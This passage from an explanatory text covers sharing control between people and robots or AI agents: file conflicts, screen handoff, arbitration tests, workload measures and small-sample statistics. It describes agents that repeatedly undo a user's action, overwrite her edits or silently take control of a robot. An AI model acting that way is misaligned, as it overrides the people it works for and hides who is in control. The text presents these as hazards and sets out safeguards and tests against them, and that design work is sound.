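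She may later let the agent send simple acknowledgements to people she already knows, once enough of its drafts of them have needed no changes. That would be a small version of Utah's planned loosening, and it should be as easy to reverse.

### When the user and the agent work at the same time

Suppose an agent scans a user's inbox every ten minutes and archives whatever needs no reply. If she drags a message back into the inbox because she wants to deal with it tonight, the agent will archive it again, and will do so each time she moves it back, much as MCAS repeated its command after each correction by the pilots. The software should record that she moved the message and prevent the agent from changing it until she says otherwise.

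Shared files cause a less visible problem. A coding agent reads a settings file at 10:00. At 10:02 the user changes a time limit in it from 30 seconds to 60 and saves the file. At 10:03 the agent saves its own version, which has a new line at the bottom but still has the old limit of 30. This overwrites the user's change without an error message. Both had permission to edit the file, and they didn't disagree about the limit.

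The simplest protection is for the software to check, just before the agent saves a file, whether the file has changed since the agent read it. If it has, the software blocks the save, and the agent reads the file again and makes its change to the new version. A lock, which lets only one party edit at a time, also works, but if an agent holds the lock for forty minutes, the user cannot edit the file during that time.

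For longer jobs, the agent can work on a separate copy, which version control software merges with the user's version at the end. The software can usually combine changes to different lines, but it doesn't check whether the changes work together. If the user renames a function while the agent writes new code that calls it by its old name, the two versions may merge without warning, and the program will then fail. A person or the agent therefore has to run the tests after the merge as well as before it.

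Version control also can't restore work that nobody has recorded in it. Auto mode lets edits inside the project run unchecked on the assumption that the user can reverse them, but she can't recover her own unrecorded changes if an edit overwrites them. According to Anthropic, the screening model is now given information on whether there is unrecorded work before it evaluates a command that could discard it. Ordinary edits skip the screening, so they still need the check before saving.

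A screen is harder to share than a file because it has only one pointer and one keyboard focus. *Human-Agent Interaction & Trust*, an overview of research on agents that use computers, describes a person and an agent sharing a browser that the person can take over at any point. This is traded control. The person might take over to type a password, solve a problem the agent can't, or make a payment. Her first click should stop the agent's input at once, since they will produce nonsense if they both type into the same form. While she types the password, the software should also stop sending pictures of the page to the model.

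Returning control of the screen to the agent requires more care than taking it. The agent may have planned to click a button in the lower right corner, but the user has since moved to a page with a "Confirm order" button in the same spot. The software should discard any pending clicks, as I3L does with a robot's planned movements, and send the model a new screenshot before doing anything else. The screenshot may not show that the user has already bought a train ticket, and the agent could buy a second one. A short note from the user ("paid, just save the receipt") would prevent this, so the button that returns control should have a text box beside it.

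## Testing an arbitration scheme

A text box beside the button that returns control will prevent the purchase of a second train ticket only if people type in it, and the designer has to watch them to find out whether they do. Deadlines, thresholds and override rules need testing for the same reason. The designer should show four things before anyone relies on a scheme, and should set a pass mark for each before the first trial.

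| What to show | Measure | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The pair does better than the human alone and the agent alone | Success, time and harm for all three, with the same number of staff | Leaving out the agent alone |
| Disagreements end safely | Share of staged disagreements that reach a safe state in time, and the closest distance to a hazard | Counting only collisions |
| Transfers succeed in the time available | Share in which the recipient has steady control before the limit | Timing the first touch, or leaving out people who never respond |
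| People know who is in control | Answers to questions at random moments, compared with the log | Asking people how aware they felt |

### Doing better than either party alone

Many schemes meet only half of the first requirement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the human-AI pair outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. A designer who compares the pair only with an unaided human could therefore approve a scheme that would work better with one party removed.

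*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis in which human-AI pairs beat the better party by 0.46 when the human was stronger and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. People may be overruling an agent that is right, so a test should count the overrides that made the result worse as well as those that improved it. In the newer data, pairs also did better when each party had its own part of the task, but the studies differed in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause.

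These tasks were mostly decisions and creative work, and steering a robot may differ. In the SAPS study, a robot arm and its user did far better together than either did alone.

The comparison must also account for operator time. An operator who steers one delivery robot all day may complete 98 of every 100 deliveries, while the same operator sharing control with twenty robots completes 96 of every 100 but makes far more deliveries per hour of her time. Whether the lower success rate is acceptable depends on what happened in the two extra failures per 100 deliveries.

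### Checking whether people know who is in control

People are poor judges of their own awareness. Tesla drivers interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* said they were more aware of their surroundings with Autopilot on, but according to the study, fatigue and overreliance may reduce their actual awareness. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla Model X* reports that one driver, when asked to turn the autopilot back on, replied that they had thought it was already on.

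*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* divides mode awareness into knowing how the automation works and knowing its current state. A tester can check both by pausing a simulator at a random moment, blanking the screen and asking, "Who is steering?" and "What will happen if you let go of the joystick?"

The first question has two possible answers, so an operator who guesses will be right half the time. If 90 percent of answers are correct and everyone who didn't know guessed, only 80 percent of operators knew the answer. The tester should also ask operators how sure they are, because an operator who is confidently wrong won't look at the display before acting.

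### The NASA workload index

A scheme can pass all four tests and still exhaust its operator. The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales. In NASA's published procedure, people rate each scale from 0 to 100 after a task. They also choose, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

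Suppose an operator has just guided a robot round a van while two others waited for her.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | | 15 | 950 |

Her score is 950 / 15, or about 63. The separate ratings are more useful to the designer because they suggest that the queue of waiting robots was a bigger problem than the steering.

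Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which would give her a score of 50. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) reports a similar gap, 65 with weights and 52 without, among the seven people who completed the full version. Either method can be used to compare two schemes, but a designer shouldn't compare a weighted score with somebody else's unweighted one.

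According to HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the index meets only 38 percent of a checklist for developing questionnaire scales, and the original paper reported no measure of reliability. Its scores also aren't enough to decide whether to accept a scheme. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, full automation had a significantly lower workload than manual or shared control, which did not differ significantly from each other. Choosing the scheme with the lowest workload would therefore favour full automation, despite the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

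People can rate a task without interrupting it. NASA found that the ratings people gave later, while watching a replay, were much the same as those they gave during the task.

### Recording who perceives, decides and acts

The index can show that an operator had a difficult minute, but the designer also needs to know what happened during it. Lundberg and Johansson (2020) developed the Joint Control Framework for this purpose in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated...*. The framework records perceptions (when somebody receives information), decisions, and actions that affect the process, and assigns each of these events to one of six levels.

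| Level | What it concerns | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | A brief obstruction, or a closed street |
| 5. Effects | The outcome wanted | Groceries delivered and nobody hurt |
| 4. Values | Priorities and trade-offs | How late is acceptable in return for more space around people |
| 3. Generic | A plan that would suit many places | Wait, go round or turn back |
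| 2. Implementations | The plan fitted to this place | Pass this van on the left |
| 1. Physical | Objects and movements | The van's position, the wheels' speed |

The notation, called the Score, has six parallel lines, one for each level, with time running from left to right. The analyst marks each event as a point on the line for its level. A control's level depends on what it does, whatever it looks like. A lever that sets the robot's speed belongs on level 1, but a lever used to tell the agent to favour safety over punctuality belongs on level 4.

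In *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021) scored an operator's work in a simulator, where she separated two drone delivery services whose routes crossed. The researchers first chose which process and parties to follow, then put the events in order, divided them into episodes, and corrected the levels. The episode lasted 3 minutes and 23 seconds. All ten decisions were on levels 4 to 6, while all 21 perceptions and actions were on levels 2 and 3. The operator therefore had to work out from individual flight paths whether the amount of conflict was acceptable, and then turn her judgement back into altitudes and no-fly zones. A display of the overall conflict rate would have saved her part of that work.

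### A successful delivery with a hidden fault

Suppose a delivery robot meets a van, asks for help, and waits 20 seconds before deciding by itself. In this version of the software, the joystick works only while a request is open.

| Time | Party | Event | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Agent | Perception | 1 | Detects the van |
| 1 s | Agent | Decision | 3 | Chooses to ask for help |
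| 1 s | Agent | Action | 3 | Stops and sends the request |
| 15 s | Operator | Perception | 1 | Sees the van and a gap on the left |
| 19 s | Operator | Decision | 2 | Chooses to pass on the left |
| 21 s | Agent | Decision | 2 | Has no answer, so chooses to pass on the left |
| 21 s | Agent | Action | 1 | Closes the request and drives left |
| 22 s | Operator | Action | 1 | Pushes the joystick left, with no effect |
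| 23 s | Operator | Perception | 1 | Sees the robot move left |
| 27 s | Operator | Action | 1 | Releases the joystick to make the robot pause; it drives on |
| 33 s | Agent | Perception | 1 | Detects clear pavement |

The robot delivered the groceries on time and the company recorded the delivery as a success, although the operator wrongly believed from 22 to 27 seconds that she was steering. The agent had taken control at 21 seconds, and the Score contains no later event in which she perceived the change. She had no reason to suspect it, because the robot was doing what she wanted. If a child had stepped out from behind the van, she would have released the joystick and the robot would have kept going at 1.5 metres per second, unless its own sensors had detected the child.

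This fault does not show up in the success rate when the operator and the agent happen to choose the same side. A reviewer can look for it in other episodes by searching for a change of control followed by an action from the other party, with no perception of the change in between. The remedy here is to let the joystick take control at any time and to announce an expired request on the video itself.

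The software can log the agent's decisions and actions, but the operator's perceptions are harder to record. Eye tracking shows where she looked, and a replay lets the tester ask her what she took in. Scoring by hand is therefore practical only for short episodes, which should include some apparent successes as well as near misses. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* recommends the framework for designing work with AI, but when Lundberg and Johansson described it, they had not yet tried it in a complete design project or measured how much work it takes.

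### What a small study can establish

Most published schemes have had little testing with people. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no user study or an informal demonstration by the researchers. The rest had a median of 10 participants. The workload index was the most common measure, but many papers used new measures designed for a particular task, so their results are hard to compare.

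A test with ten people can reveal a common fault. If a display confuses 30 percent of users, there is a 97 percent chance that a group of ten will include at least one person it confuses. A test of that size can also establish a large difference between two schemes, but not a modest one like the gap between the best two versions of Salikutluk's office robot.

Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Suppose a team tests 60 transfers of control and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^60. That falls to 5 percent when p is about 4.9 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the scheme could still fail in about one transfer in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a shortcut for more than 30 cases: divide 3 by the number of cases. (A stricter convention, which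 leaves 2.5 percent instead of 5, raises the limit for 60 transfers to about 6 percent.)

Twenty robots that each ask for help twice an hour make 400 transfers in a ten-hour day.

| Transfers tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 400 transfers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 104 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 19 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

The calculation assumes that the transfers are independent, but they often aren't. If ten people each make six transfers, the study has sampled only ten people. Suppose one operator in ten can't hear the alert. A group of ten will include no such operator about a third of the time, and the team could then record 60 perfect transfers.

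Staging a rare event lets a team test it with fewer trials. Suppose logs show that operators fail to answer one request in 50. The team stages 60 of these silences, and the robot reaches safety every time. Its fallback could still fail in up to 5 percent of silences, which would be one failure per 1,000 requests. Establishing the same limit from ordinary requests would take 3,000 of them. The result depends on how accurate the logged rate is and how closely the staged silences resemble real ones.

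### A test plan

The tests below cover ordinary operation, then failure, then long use. A team should run the dangerous tests in simulation first and then in a closed yard, with a stop button that doesn't depend on the scheme.

| Test | What the team does | Result that sends the designer back | Choice to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each party alone | The operator steers throughout; then the agent drives with nobody to call | The scheme gives a task to the party that is worse at it | What may change hands, and who may change it |
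| 2. Routine cooperation | One operator supervises the usual number of robots | The pair does worse than the better party, or control keeps switching back and forth | Triggers, deadlines and thresholds |
| 3. Forced disagreement | The operator and the agent receive different information | The robot follows neither plan, or the software undoes a correct override | Who prevails, and for how long |
| 4. Wrong goal guess | The agent becomes confident of the wrong door | The operator can't turn the robot away in time | Goal inference, and the cap on the arbitration weight |
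| 5. Silent human | Nobody answers a request | The fallback starts too late or stops the robot somewhere dangerous | The time allowed, and the fallback |
| 6. Failed agent | The navigation software freezes or keeps repeating a command | The robot keeps moving, or the stop button fails | The boundary between the technical system and the agent |
| 7. Long use | Operators work normally for months, with occasional staged events | They respond more slowly, approve without reading or steer less well | Permissions, practice, and how often the agent asks |

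During tests 2 to 6, the team should also ask the operator who is in control. If the answers are often wrong, the designer should revisit the display and the number of modes. A change made after one test can invalidate an earlier result, so the team has to repeat any tests it could affect.

In the disagreement test, the human operator should be right in about half the trials and the agent in the other half. If the operator is always right, a scheme that always lets her override the agent will get a perfect score. For example, she might know that an ambulance is coming in one trial, and have a video feed that hides a cyclist in the next. She shouldn't know which kind of trial she is in.

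The wrong-goal test should measure how far the robot travels towards the wrong door after the operator's first correction. In some trials, the robot should start towards the correct door and the operator should change her mind halfway, because by then the agent will have a lot of evidence for her old goal.

Tests also need to cover several reasons for the operator's silence. She may be away from her desk, busy with another robot, or about to answer. A test in which she answered one second after the deadline would have exposed the fault in the van episode, but one in which she was away would not have.

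A frozen agent is fairly easy to detect because its commands stop. The team should also test an agent that sends plausible but wrong commands and reports high confidence, because only the operator or an independent sensor can catch that error.

A tester can run the same tests on an AI agent that uses a computer, working on a copy of the user's account. For the disagreement test, the tester drags a message back to the inbox after the agent has archived it. For the failed-agent test, the tester shuts down the model after the agent has filled in a payment form but before it submits the form, then checks what a user would find on returning.

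Researchers omit long-term use more often than any other test. Most of the experiments in the survey by Hagenow and colleagues lasted less than an hour, and Kargarnovin and colleagues call for studies that follow teams over time in real settings. If thirty operators each faced one staged event a week, they would produce 300 events in ten weeks, enough to put the failure rate below about 1 percent if every event ended safely. Researchers should compare response times at the start and end of the study, and have each operator steer the same short course by hand every month.

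A test should also record which jobs people stop giving the agent. Hagenow and colleagues suggest that somebody whose robot makes good coffee and terrible tea may drink more coffee. If operators start routing delivery robots around a difficult crossing, interventions will fall even though the robots are no better at crossing it.
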